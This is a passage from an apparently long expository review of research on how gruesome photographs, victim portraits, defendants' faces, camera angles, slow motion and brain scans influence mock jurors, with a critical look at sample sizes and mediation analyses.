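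Experiments that compared gruesome photographs with neutral ones disagree, as one would expect if the effect is small. One tested 108 Australian schoolteachers and found no effect on judgments of guilt. In Salerno's two experiments from 2017, with 193 and 354 people, gruesome photographs increased convictions only when they were in colour. A 2016 dissertation by Perez, with 407 online participants judging an aggravated assault, also found more convictions. But Perez paired the photographs with written descriptions, which may explain part of the increase.

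Detecting a modest change in verdicts takes a large experiment. Suppose 40% of people convict after seeing a neutral photograph and 50% after seeing a gruesome one, a difference that would be important in a real court. A researcher would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Perez had about 200 for each type of photograph. Van Doorn and colleagues counted a sample as adequate if it had at least 50 people in each condition, and only Salerno's experiments met that threshold. With groups of 50, the difference would have to be around 28 points for a researcher to have the same chance of detecting it.

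A small study that finds nothing is weak evidence against a modest effect. But a modest effect will reach statistical significance in a small study only if chance has exaggerated it. If significant results are also easier to publish, the published record will overstate the effect. This is a good reason not to treat the doubling found in 1997, or the fourfold rise found in 2006, as an estimate of the effect in general.

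Van Doorn and colleagues also warn about unpublished results, and graduate theses suggest the concern is reasonable. Several of the experiments that found no effect on verdicts come from theses, although Perez's thesis did find one. *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions* (Bean, 2020), also a thesis, found no effect on verdicts in its first experiment but more guilty verdicts, through disgust, in its second.

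### Experiments that found no effect

The most direct challenge to the 1997 result is *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making* (Nemeth, 2002), a study from Louisiana State University. Nemeth tried to replicate and extend the result with a simulated trial in which the defendant could be sentenced to death. Participants saw highly gruesome, mildly gruesome or control photographs, and the testimony was also either highly or mildly gruesome. Neither the photographs nor the testimony affected verdicts or sentences.

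But the experiment failed its manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed the intended difference. They did not rate the supposedly gruesome evidence as any more gruesome than the rest, so it is hard to conclude much from the experiment about the effect of gore. An American experiment by Edwards and Mottarella (2014), with 532 students, had a similar problem. Participants did not find its graphic evidence particularly gruesome, and the evidence did not significantly change their negative emotions.

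The design may also explain why Nemeth's result differs from the 1997 result. Douglas and his colleagues compared people who saw photographs with people who saw none, whereas Nemeth's control group apparently saw photographs too. If most of the effect comes from seeing any photograph at all, Nemeth's experiment had little chance of reproducing the 1997 result.

In a second experiment, Nemeth made some participants angry or sad before they judged the case. Others had a neutral mood induction and saw either highly or mildly gruesome photographs. Again there was no effect on verdicts, but participants who saw the highly gruesome photographs were more likely to choose a death sentence. This may not be an error, since the cruelty of a murder can matter to the sentence. The finding also needs replication because it is a single positive result among several null ones.

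In *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Forensic Judgments*, Phalen (2018) tested forensic psychologists, who advise courts on whether a defendant is competent (well enough to understand and take part in the trial) and whether the defendant was legally sane at the time of the crime. A review that Phalen cites found that evaluators disagreed in 15% to 30% of competency decisions and 25% to 35% of sanity decisions.

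Phalen gave lay people and forensic psychologists a case with gruesome colour photographs, the same photographs in black and white, or a written description of them. The type of presentation made no difference to either group's judgments of competence, sanity or mental illness. She had expected the colour photographs to make participants more likely to find the defendant competent and sane, because those findings can lead to punishment, and she had expected a larger effect in lay people than in the experts.

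People without training were unaffected too, so the psychologists' training does not explain the result. The psychologists did reason more selectively, using evidence about competency to judge competency and evidence about insanity to judge sanity, while the lay participants used various kinds of evidence for both. But expertise does not protect against all bias. In an earlier experiment that Phalen describes, researchers randomly told forensic psychologists that they were working for the prosecution or for the defence, and the psychologists' opinions favoured the side they thought had hired them.

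The question people are asked may matter more than who answers it. Disgust at a killing might make someone want to punish the defendant, but the same brutality might also look like a sign of madness, and the two reactions could cancel out. Phalen's results don't test that explanation, but they show why it's risky to assume that a photograph that affects judgments of guilt will affect every other judgment in the case.

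### From mock jurors to real juries

Most participants in these experiments were students. Van Doorn and colleagues rated Perez's and Salerno's samples as representative, which seems generous because both recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its users are more varied than psychology students, but they are not a random sample of the people a court might summon. The effect might be larger or smaller in other people.

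Another difficulty is that the cases used in experiments may be weaker than those that reach trial. In the 2006 experiment, more than nine in ten participants acquitted when they saw no photographs, and a prosecutor would probably not want to bring a case that weak. A weak case leaves a photograph far more room to raise the conviction rate than a strong one does. Bright's thesis also found that gruesome information could raise estimates of guilt, especially when the other evidence was weak. The experiments are therefore most informative about close and weak cases, and we shouldn't subtract their percentages from conviction rates in ordinary murder trials.

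Experiments that use short written trial summaries may exaggerate the effect of gruesome photographs. A participant who reads for a few minutes and then sees several photographs has little else to remember, whereas a real juror may hear witnesses for days. Researchers can partly fix this with longer, more realistic materials. Phalen, Salerno and colleagues (2023), for example, showed a trial video to 1,261 White participants, many more than in any of the nine experiments that van Doorn and colleagues reviewed.

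Van Doorn and colleagues think the experiments have probably underestimated the influence of emotion, because real jurors carry real responsibility and so may react more strongly to the photographs. That is plausible, but responsibility could also make jurors more careful about the evidence. Without data from real trials, it is uncertain whether the experiments underestimate or overestimate the influence.

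Real jurors also deliberate, but nearly all the evidence here concerns people deciding alone. Combining individual opinions can enlarge or shrink an effect even before deliberation begins. If twelve jurors form their first opinions independently, and each has a 50% chance of leaning towards guilt, at least seven will do so in about 39% of juries. If a photograph raises each juror's chance to 60%, about 67% of juries will start with a majority for guilt, so a 10-point shift in individuals produces a 28-point shift in juries.

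In a weak case, gruesome photographs can shift individual jurors more than they shift the initial majorities on juries. With the 2006 figures, the chance that a juror favours conviction rises by 32 points, from 8.8% to 41.2%, but the share of juries that start with a majority for guilt rises from almost zero to only about 18%.

Deliberation could then change these opening positions, since jurors might talk each other out of an emotional reaction or spread it. There is little evidence on which is more common with gruesome photographs, though the American Bar Foundation's *The Probative Versus Prejudicial Effect of Gruesome Photographs in Court* describes a project that includes group deliberation and comparisons with neutral photographs and verbal descriptions. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom* (2025), a study of a related kind of evidence, four mock juries deliberated after seeing printed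 models of human skeletal remains. Their verdicts did not consistently match what the members individually believed.

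## How disgust and anger change the weighing of other evidence

A gruesome photograph can make jurors more likely to convict even when it gives them no new reason to think that the defendant did it. Psychologists often explain this in three steps. The photograph arouses an emotion, the emotion creates a wish to blame someone, and the juror then interprets the rest of the evidence in a way that justifies the blame. She would think that the defendant was guilty because the prosecution's witnesses were convincing and the alibi was weak, not because the picture was horrible.

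In 1976, Oliver and Griffitt found that mock jurors treated an injured employee more generously after seeing photographs of the injury. They concluded that emotional arousal was the cause, but True (2026) points out in *How a Classic Psychological Study Contributed to the Understanding of Graphic Evidence* that they had not asked participants what they felt.

### Two theories of emotion and blame

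In Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model, a feeling can influence a judgment directly or indirectly. The influence is direct when people treat the feeling as information about the question. A juror disgusted by a photograph, for example, may mistake her disgust for a sense that the defendant is guilty. The influence is indirect when the feeling affects which facts she notices and remembers, and how she interprets them. Van Doorn and colleagues explain that Forgas expected feelings to matter less when people know exactly what information they need, and more when they approach a judgment without a fixed plan.

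In Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people who see that something terrible has happened want to blame somebody, so they look for facts that make a person seem culpable and discount facts that excuse him. This bias should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, because there is little to reinterpret when guilt is obvious. Bright found that gruesome information counted for more when the other evidence was weak, which fits that expectation.

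A photograph can greatly change a juror's mind by distorting how she weighs the other evidence, even if she doesn't treat the photograph itself as proof of anything. Suppose she starts with even odds of guilt, the prosecution's other evidence deserves a likelihood ratio of 6, and the defence's deserves ¼. If the two are independent, her odds should be 1 × 6 × ¼ = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Suppose a photograph with a likelihood ratio of 1 then leads her to treat the two ratios as 8 and ½. Her odds become 4, a probability of 80%, and the excess shift is 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7. This is also a problem for harmless-error review, because an appeals court that relies on the strength of the other evidence assumes that the jurors weighed it properly.

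### Why the particular emotion might matter

Both theories treat most bad feelings alike, but other researchers expect different emotions to have different effects. According to Bandes and Salerno, angry people tend to feel certain, think less thoroughly and want to punish. Sad people tend to feel uncertain and helpless, and to think carefully. Sympathy makes people want to help, which in a criminal trial could lead them to want to punish the offender for the victim's sake. Disgust, like anger, comes with certainty, and Salerno and Phalen link both emotions to blame and punishment. Van Doorn and colleagues suggest that disgust may instead make people want to keep their distance.

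Anger and disgust may influence jurors more together than separately. Medical Xpress's *Moral outrage may influence jurors' emotions in age of video* (2013) describes a study in which mock jurors who felt both were more confident in a guilty verdict because they were more morally outraged. Disgust predicted outrage more consistently than anger did. All the participants saw the same evidence, so the study can't show how a particular picture affected them.

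Of the nine experiments that van Doorn and colleagues reviewed, six tested whether disgust statistically accounted for some of the effect of gruesome evidence on verdicts. It did in three, a higher proportion than for any other emotion, and the reviewers gave those three the most weight. Anger did so in two of eight experiments, sadness in two of six and fear in one of six. One of the two positive results for anger was for anger at the defendant, not at the event. The reviewers conclude that the findings support theories of specific emotions and do not support Forgas's or Alicke's model, since both imply that any strong negative feeling should push people towards a guilty verdict.

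That conclusion seems too quick, because an emotion can fail this kind of test if the photographs did not arouse it, even if it would have influenced the verdict. In the first of Salerno's 2017 experiments, angrier participants convicted more often, but the gruesome photographs did not make people angrier. Perez's experiment is better evidence that emotions differ in their influence on verdicts. Gruesome evidence raised anger and anxiety in that experiment, but neither accounted for the verdicts, whereas disgust, sadness and contempt did.

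### The same photographs with and without colour

In two experiments reported in *Seeing Red* (2017), Jessica Salerno gave online participants evidence from a murder trial, including written descriptions of the victim's injuries and some neutral photographs. One group saw no other pictures. Another also saw gruesome photographs of the victim in colour, and a third saw the same photographs in black and white. Colour adds little relevant information if nobody disputes how much blood there was, so removing it varies the photographs' emotional force while keeping their content almost the same.

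In the first experiment, with 193 participants, the colour photographs raised disgust, and more disgusted participants were more likely to convict. The black-and-white photographs had neither effect. *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (ASU News, 2017) reported that people who saw the colour photographs were 2.5 times as likely to convict as those who only learned of the injuries in words. The effect was stronger in people who tend to notice their bodily sensations. That fits the direct route in Forgas's model, since people who notice their physical reactions have more of a feeling to consult.

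In the second experiment, which had 354 participants, Salerno also varied whether the defence case was strong or weak. Participants who saw no gruesome photographs rated the defence evidence more highly when the case was stronger and were less likely to convict, as they should. Gruesome photographs made participants much less sensitive to the difference, as one would expect if they were discounting evidence that got in the way of blaming someone.

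CONCEPT's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, a digest with long extracts from the paper, reports that only people with high bodily awareness became less sensitive to the strength of the defence. Black-and-white photographs also reduced sensitivity in this group. Salerno attributes the reduction to disgust, but that is hard to reconcile with her finding that showing the photographs in black and white eliminated their effect on disgust. Something else about the photographs may have made people discount the defence.

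The difference between colour and black and white was also weaker in the second experiment, where it was marginal rather than significant as in the first. If the six groups in the second experiment were equal in size, each had 59 people. That is large for this field, but small for measuring how the photograph, the defence case and a personal trait interact.

### A severed leg and an unrelated question

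The guardrail experiment is a cleaner test because the photograph of the severed leg gave no information about liability. Salerno and Phalen recruited 223 people and excluded 12 who misreported which version of the photograph they had seen, if any. Everyone saw neutral photographs of the car and guardrail. Two of the three groups also saw the photograph of the leg, one in colour and the other in black and white. They saw it during the plaintiff's testimony, the medical testimony and the plaintiff's closing statement.

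Participants gave a verdict and also rated how far they agreed with five inferences from the plaintiff's evidence and five from the defence's. Salerno and Phalen chose inferences that had nothing to do with the injury, for example that the company knew a component of the guardrail was unsafe. They then estimated how strongly the photograph was linked to disgust, disgust to agreement with each side, and agreement to the verdict. An indirect effect is roughly the product of the links:

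| Arguments | Photograph to disgust | Disgust to agreement | Agreement to liable verdict | Reported indirect effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.24 | 0.35 (0.09 to 0.76) |
| Defence's | 0.48 | −0.19 | −2.76 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.62) |

Participants who felt more disgust agreed more with the plaintiff's unrelated arguments and less with the defence's, and both tendencies were associated with finding the company liable. If the indirect effects are in log odds, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, they correspond to odds of a liable verdict about 1.4 times as high through more agreement with the plaintiff's arguments and 1.3 times as high through less agreement with the defence's.

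Yet the photograph did not significantly change how often people found the company liable. The analysis of damages included 153 participants who had found the company liable, of whom 101 had seen the photograph and 52 had not. If the three original groups were about equal in size, roughly 72% of the people who saw the photograph found the company liable, compared with 74% of those who did not see it.

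The photograph did not raise damages either. The average award was about $6.0 million among people who saw it and $7.1 million among those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Salerno and Phalen take this as a sign that the photograph added no information about how severe the injury was.

Showing the leg in black and white did not significantly reduce people's reaction, although black and white had done so in the murder case, so Salerno and Phalen combined the colour and black-and-white groups. They suggest that one picture of a limb may have less impact than several pictures, or than a picture of a child or of someone's whole body or face. If the leg aroused only moderate disgust, there was less disgust for black and white to reduce. With only about 70 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

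### Did disgust cause the verdicts?

Only the first link in the table, from photograph to disgust, was tested by random assignment. The other links are correlations. Mediation analysis, the statistical method that combines the links, cannot by itself show that these correlations are causal.

Suppose the photograph makes everyone a little more disgusted, but disgust has no influence on verdicts. Suppose also that some participants become more absorbed in the plaintiff's story than others, and that they both feel more disgust and find for him more often. A researcher who multiplied the photograph's real effect on disgust by the misleading correlation between disgust and verdicts would find an indirect effect that does not exist. Something like this may have happened in the guardrail experiment. Participants who reported more anger, sadness, fear or sympathy were also more likely to find the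 company liable, even though the photograph had not significantly raised any of those emotions.

People's existing attitudes could mislead a researcher in the same way. In *Construing Motive in Videotaped Killings*, Goodman-Delahunty, Greene and Hsiao (1998) showed 198 mock jurors surveillance footage of a robber shooting a shop clerk. The only dispute was whether he had planned the shooting. Supporters of the death penalty were more likely than opponents to see criminal intent in the footage. If supporters also react more strongly to violence, their attitudes could explain both their emotions and their reading of the evidence.

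The verdict could also influence the emotions. Salerno and Phalen list the verdict first among their measures and the emotions last. If participants answered in that order, they had already chosen a verdict when they rated the arguments and described their feelings, and may have adjusted those answers to match it.

In a much larger study, *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025) gave 2,041 people one of three civil cases. Participants who felt more resentment, outrage and disgust towards the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence, even on questions such as whether a widow had lost at least 20 years with her husband. The pattern held in a case where the defence evidence was more persuasive overall. But here too, participants gave their verdicts first, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test causation and that reaching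 a judgment may intensify the emotion.

A separate problem is that verdicts did not differ. A photograph's total effect is the sum of its effects through disgust and every other route. If disgust did lead to more liable verdicts in the guardrail case, either the sample was too small to reveal the overall increase, or something else about the photograph made participants less likely to find the defendant liable. Perhaps some thought the plaintiff's lawyers were trying to manipulate them. A court cannot tell from an indirect effect how many verdicts a photograph would change.

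Experiments can test the causal claim more directly by assigning the emotion at random, and some have done this with anger. In research that Salerno and Phalen cite, people made angry by an unrelated experience judged the same act as more intentional than other people did. That supports one step of the causal claim, but Nemeth found no effect on verdicts after making mock jurors angry or sad. The corresponding test for disgust would arouse it with something other than the victim's body.

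### Asking for less proof

Emotion might lower the amount of proof a juror requires without changing her view of the evidence. Saul Kassin and David Garfield tested this in 1991. According to True, 48 participants read the transcript of a trial for a fatal stabbing and watched a relevant video, an irrelevant video or none. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues report that people who saw footage of a real murder victim, and believed it showed the victim in their case, lowered their standard of proof.

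There was no significant difference in verdicts. Kassin and Garfield thought this was because the evidence against the defendant was too weak. That makes sense, since a juror who thinks guilt is 30% likely will acquit whether she requires 90% or 80%. People lowered their standard of proof only if they believed the body belonged to the case. This suggests that they wanted to blame someone for that particular death, since horror alone should have the same effect no matter whose body it was. But with about 16 people in each group, the experiment is too small to settle the matter.

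Graphic material can also have the opposite effect. In *Graphic Evidence of Violence*, mock jurors who already leaned towards the defence required more proof after reading the graphic version of the case. They may have been guarding against their own reactions.

### Ratings of unrelated evidence as a test of prejudice

Although the mechanism is uncertain, a change in how people rate unrelated evidence is the clearest sign of prejudice these experiments can provide. A rise in convictions is harder to interpret, because jurors may have learned something from the photograph or may now require less proof. By contrast, a photograph of a severed leg has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that the company knew its guardrail was unsafe. If seeing the photograph makes people agree more with that claim, the whole increase is unwarranted, and researchers can tell this without knowing the right verdict.

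Salerno's comparison of strong and weak defence cases has the same advantage. We don't need to know the correct conviction rate to know that a stronger defence should lower it. In a hypothetical example, 60% of mock jurors convict when the defence is weak and 40% when it is strong, but among those who see a photograph, 62% and 58% do. The photograph has cut the benefit of a strong defence from 20 points to 4. A researcher who tested only the weak defence would find that the photograph made a difference of two points, and might call it harmless.

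These tests work only if the photograph has no bearing on the other evidence. If a photograph confirms one detail of a witness's account, a juror can reasonably trust the witness more about other things. Phalen and colleagues similarly argue that a juror who thinks a defendant is immoral may have some reason to believe that he acted badly, but no reason to change her mind about what the plaintiff did.

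The researcher also has to compare people who saw the photograph with people who did not, because participants were randomly assigned to those groups. In the guardrail experiment, Salerno and Phalen report the links through disgust, but not whether the group that saw the photograph of the leg agreed more with the plaintiff's arguments overall. They do describe such a result from research then in progress on a murder trial. Participants who saw gruesome photographs agreed more with unrelated prosecution arguments, and less with unrelated defence testimony, than participants who only heard the injuries described. Researchers could strengthen the test further by collecting these ratings before participants give a verdict, when they have no decision to defend.

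## Portraits, faces, camera angles and decorative pictures

A picture can influence a decision without disgusting anyone. Prosecutors in some American states can show jurors a portrait of a murder victim taken while she was alive, and jurors can see the defendant's face throughout the trial. Lawyers also play videos and display brain scans. Some of these pictures may change how jurors feel about a person, while others make a statement easier to believe or an action look more deliberate.

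### Photographs of the victim alive

A murder victim's appearance in life seldom helps to show who killed her, so judges have often kept portraits out of the guilt phase of the trial. Rychlak (2016), in *I See Dead People*, cites *State v. Adams* (2013), in which Tennessee's highest court pointed out that the crime-scene photographs already proved the victim had existed and that nobody disputed it. Judges elsewhere have been more willing to admit portraits. One federal appeals court allowed them as evidence of the victim's identity, which the government has to prove.

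Four states have largely taken this decision away from judges. Tennessee's Victim Life Photo Act, in force since July 2015, makes an "appropriate" photograph of the victim alive admissible in any homicide prosecution if the prosecutor offers it to show the victim's general appearance and condition. Oklahoma has the same provision, as an exception to the usual balancing under its version of Rule 403. The Oregon Legislature's *Photograph of victim in prosecution for criminal homicide* (1987) is similar but leaves out the word "appropriate". Utah lets prosecutors use a photograph "to establish that the victim was a human being", among other purposes. According to Rychlak, some judges under these laws still claim the power to exclude a portrait but in practice always admit it.

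Victims' families and their supporters campaigned for these laws. The Knox County District Attorney General's *Supporting the Victim Life Photo Bill* argues that jurors otherwise see the victim only as a damaged body, which can't convey who the person was. That is a serious point about how a trial treats the dead, but a victim's warm smile doesn't make the defendant more likely to be guilty. A portrait's likelihood ratio on the question of guilt is therefore usually about 1.

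Phalen, Salerno and colleagues, in *White Mock Jurors’ Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs*, tested how portraits affect jurors. Their 1,261 White participants watched a 27-minute video about a man on trial for murdering his wife, whose death the defence called a suicide. The researchers told each participant that she was White, Black or Latina, then showed them no photographs of her, three portraits, three autopsy photographs of a knife wound in her neck, or all six. Smiling volunteers posed for the portraits, three women for each race. The researchers used the same autopsy photographs for every race but darkened the skin when the victim was Black.

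| | No photographs | Portraits only | Autopsy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voted guilty** | | | | |
| White victim | 45.4% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 52.1% |
| Black victim | 50.9% | 49.5% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| Latina victim | 52.4% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| All victims | 49.5% | 50.6% | 57.5% | 52.2% |
| **Anger and disgust (1 to 5)** | | | | |
| White victim | 2.37 | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.03 |
| Black victim | 2.64 | 2.75 | 2.87 | 2.79 |
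| Latina victim | 2.42 | 2.57 | 2.90 | 2.83 |

On their own, the autopsy photographs made participants angrier and more disgusted when the victim was White or Latina, and participants who felt more of these emotions were more likely to convict. The indirect effect through anger and disgust was 0.30 for a White victim and 0.25 for a Latina victim, which multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by about 1.35 and 1.28. For a Black victim the effect was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.29, so it may have been zero.

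Portraits alone did not significantly change participants' emotions for any victim. But among participants who saw portraits of a White victim, adding autopsy photographs raised sympathy and sadness as well as anger and disgust. Phalen and colleagues found no such increases for Black or Latina victims. They conclude that portraits could widen the gap between how juries treat cases with White victims and cases with other victims.

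However, the effect through sympathy was only 0.05, which would raise a 50% chance of conviction to about 51%. It is also the effect of adding autopsy photographs for someone who has seen the portraits, whereas a judge deciding whether to admit a portrait usually needs to know the effect of adding the portrait for someone who has seen the autopsy photographs. Among participants who saw the autopsy photographs, those who also saw portraits convicted less often, whatever the victim's race. The overall difference of five points could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the portrait laws increase convictions.

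The racial difference is also uncertain. The autopsy photographs alone raised anger and disgust by 0.58 points for the White victim and 0.23 for the Black victim. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between those increases, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.08 to 0.78. Most of the gap arises because participants who saw no photographs were angrier when the victim was Black. Participants who saw only the autopsy photographs reported nearly the same anger and disgust for both victims. The evidence for a racial difference is somewhat stronger among participants who saw portraits, where the increases were 0.49 for the White victim and 0.04 for the Black victim, but that gap is only borderline statistically significant.

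If the difference is real, it might come from White participants caring less about a Black victim. Phalen and colleagues also suggest that the wound may have stood out less against darker skin, so part of the difference might come from how visible the wound was.

This experiment avoids one weakness of the guardrail study, because some participants gave their verdicts before reporting their emotions and others afterwards, and the order made no significant difference. But the researchers excluded 490 people who had seen photographs but did not report them. People in the group without photographs could not fail that check, so the groups may have differed in how attentive they were.

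Portraits sometimes carry information. Phalen and colleagues mention that a photograph of a victim in a fur coat and jewellery might support a theory that her killer wanted to rob her. The portraits they used may not have been entirely neutral. The defence said that the victim had killed herself, and a neighbour testified that she had been depressed, so a juror might have taken her broad smile as evidence against suicide. That evidence would be weak, because depressed people also smile for photographs.

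### The defendant's face

A victim's portrait might influence jurors through sympathy, but a defendant's face can affect whether they believe him and how harshly they want to punish him. People quickly form impressions of a stranger's trustworthiness from his face, and they tend to agree with one another, although these impressions only weakly predict how he behaves.

*Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (Wilson and Rule, 2015) used photographs of 742 convicted murderers in Florida, half on death row and half serving life sentences. People tended to rate the faces of the death-row inmates as less trustworthy. A second study found the same link among people who were sentenced and later exonerated. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate’s Face May Seal His Fate*, Wilson and Rule argue that this second result rules out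 the idea that worse criminals simply look more sinister.

Other explanations are possible. The photographs came from prison records, and the jurors had seen the defendants in court, not these pictures. A man photographed after a death sentence might look grimmer because of the sentence. Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried to replicate the finding with the original photographs, with several images of each person and with a larger set of people, and found little support for it each time. The ratings also changed significantly depending on which image of a person was used, so a face may look untrustworthy partly because the photograph is unflattering.

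Two other studies have also found the link. Wilson and Rule (2016), in *Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions are Associated with Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes*, reported it among convicted murderers in Arkansas. Hong, Chua and Freeman (2023), in *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments*, found it with 400 of the White men from the original Florida set. They attribute Kramer and Gardner's result to a smaller sample of faces and too little variation among them. Their own study reused the Florida faces, so it shows that new raters judge those faces similarly, but the Arkansas study comes closer to a new test of whether faces influence sentencing.

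Hong and colleagues found a small association. When the raters had received no training against facial stereotypes, each standard-deviation increase in a trustworthiness rating was associated with 6% lower odds of a death sentence. If half the inmates are on death row, that lowers the chance from 50% to about 48.5%. One person's rating is a noisy measure of how a face looks to most people, so the average rating from a group of people would probably predict sentences better.

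Experiments are more convincing because researchers can assign a face to a case at random. In *Can we reduce facial biases?* (2020), Jaeger and colleagues gave participants fictional court cases with photographs of the parties. In a pretest with 320 people, defendants who looked untrustworthy lost more often. In another experiment, participants gave one verdict before seeing the faces and another afterwards. Most kept their first verdict, but those who changed it usually did so in line with the stereotype.

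Hong and colleagues gave the same small-claims cases to 197 untrained participants. A trustworthy-looking defendant had 0.66 times the odds of losing, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 40%. The researchers chose faces that looked especially trustworthy or untrustworthy, digitally exaggerated them, and matched each defendant with a plaintiff who looked the opposite, so most real pairs of litigants would differ less. The defendant's appearance did not affect how much compensation participants awarded.

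In these cases, the face probably changed whom people believed. It can also change how much punishment people think is right. Hong and colleagues told participants that guilt was beyond doubt and asked only about the sentence. Participants still recommended harsher sentences for the men who were actually on death row. Although a face may help identify a robber, it isn't evidence of his character.

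### Pictures that make a claim feel true

A photograph can also make people believe a statement that it does nothing to support. In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012), Eryn Newman, Maryanne Garry and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the celebrity at work. Some participants had to judge quickly whether the claim that each celebrity was alive was true, and others judged the claim that each was dead.

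When people did not know the celebrity, the photograph made them more likely to accept both the claim that the celebrity was alive and the claim that the celebrity was dead. If the photographs had merely made the celebrities seem lively, people would have accepted "alive" more often and "dead" less often. Photographs also made people more likely to accept general knowledge claims, such as the claim that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump, even though a photograph of a giraffe standing still is no evidence for it.

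One explanation is that a picture makes the subject of a claim easier to imagine, and people mistake this ease for a sign that the claim is true. Short verbal descriptions of the celebrities had a similar effect, so the mistake is not limited to photographs. The same mistake may also have contributed to the effect of the neutral crime-scene photographs in Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's 2006 experiment.

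That connection is speculative. Newman's participants judged isolated claims quickly, often with almost no other information, while mock jurors have a whole case to consider. Most trials also include a prosecution story and a defence story, and a photograph of the crime scene might make both easier to imagine.

### Camera angle and slow motion

A video of a confession is evidence of what the suspect said, but the camera's position can bias how people judge it. In *Videotaped Confessions* (1986), Daniel Lassiter and Audrey Irvine showed people the same confession filmed from different positions. People saw the confession as least coerced when the camera focused on the suspect, most coerced when it focused on the interrogator, and in between when it showed both men equally.

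Lassiter thinks this happens because people attribute more control to whoever is most visible. If the suspect fills the screen, his confession seems to be his own choice, and viewers give less weight to the interrogator's pressure. In later work, Lassiter and his colleagues found that the camera's position could also change verdicts in simulated trials, and that experienced judges and police officers showed the same bias when judging whether a confession was voluntary.

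The excess shift is hard to isolate here because different camera angles don't show the same information. A camera pointed only at the suspect misses an interrogator who leans across the table or clenches his fist. A viewer who sees the interrogator do this is right to doubt the confession more. But viewers of the suspect-only recording should notice that they are missing something, and they seem to treat the angle as neutral.

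Playback speed can also prejudice judgment. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people either surveillance footage of a real killing or video of violent collisions in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the person had acted intentionally. This was partly because the person seemed to have had more time to decide, even to viewers who knew how much time had really passed.

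Suppose a robber fires two seconds after a shop clerk moves. When the video is played at quarter speed, viewers watch him for eight seconds before the shot, which feels like long enough to form a plan, even though he had only two. This could decide a murder case in which the only dispute is whether he meant to kill.

Slow motion can also reveal details that a viewer would otherwise miss, such as whether the clerk reached for a weapon before the robber raised his gun. A juror should use those details, but should not infer from the slower playback that the people in it had more time to think. Slowing a recording can therefore improve judgments about the order of events while making judgments about intent worse.

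### Brain scans

Psychologists once expected brain scans to be especially persuasive, but later evidence suggests we shouldn't assume that any striking picture will sway people. Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019) trace much of the concern about brain scans to experiments by McCabe and Castel in their paper *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*. McCabe and Castel gave people summaries of invented studies, such as one linking television to mathematical ability. Readers thought the scientific reasoning made more sense when the summary came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph, a different kind of brain map or no picture.

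Several later teams failed to reproduce the result, including one that used much larger samples. That team included Newman and Garry, who had found that photographs make claims feel true. The effect of irrelevant neuroscience in words has held up better, including in larger tests. People find bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when someone adds a remark about the brain.

Mock-trial experiments support the same conclusion. Defence lawyers usually use brain scans to argue for leniency, for instance by showing damage that may have made a defendant impulsive. Aono and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared an expert's testimony about the brain with the same testimony plus an image. None of the experiments, including one with 1,170 participants, found that the image significantly changed verdicts or sentences.

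Comparing brain images with no brain evidence at all can credit the images with an effect that expert testimony largely produced. In one study of a murderer whom the prosecution's expert called a high future risk, mock jurors who heard expert testimony about brain damage were 12 times less likely to choose a death sentence than those who heard only about his psychosis. Those who also saw brain images were 22 times less likely to do so than the psychosis-only group. The difference between jurors who saw the images and those who only heard about the brain damage was not significant, though the study had only 208 participants.

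These results do not rule out a small effect of brain images. When Schweitzer and colleagues combined four experiments with 1,374 participants, testimony with images reduced guilty verdicts by 12% compared with no expert evidence, while testimony alone made no significant difference. However, verdicts did not differ significantly between testimony with images and testimony alone.

A scan may be less persuasive than a photograph because most people can't interpret it. Anyone can look at a picture of a room and imagine a murder there, but jurors need an expert to tell them which patch of grey is damaged and why it matters. Once the expert has explained that, the scan gives them little more to imagine.

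## Pictures in moral judgment, and whether the feeling is information

The feelings a photograph arouses can mislead people, but they can sometimes help them judge well. Someone who winces at a picture of a burned hand may understand the injury better than someone who has only read about it. Looking at how pictures affect moral judgment outside the courtroom helps show when a feeling informs a judgment and when it distorts one.

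### Picturing the person who is harmed

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. In the trolley dilemma, someone can divert the train so that it kills one person instead of five. Both choices kill one person to save five, but people usually find the push much harder to accept. The psychologist Joshua Greene suspects that mental images are part of the reason. He explains in WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012) that people may picture an event when they hear it described, and then respond emotionally to the picture.

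Amit and Greene ran three experiments on the role of imagery in moral judgment (*You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, 2012; Spanish translation, *Como ves, los fines no justifican los medios*, 2015). In the first, about 50 people did two memory tasks, one with coloured shapes and one with verbal descriptions of the shapes. Those who did better with the shapes relative to the descriptions were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several (correlation 0.37).

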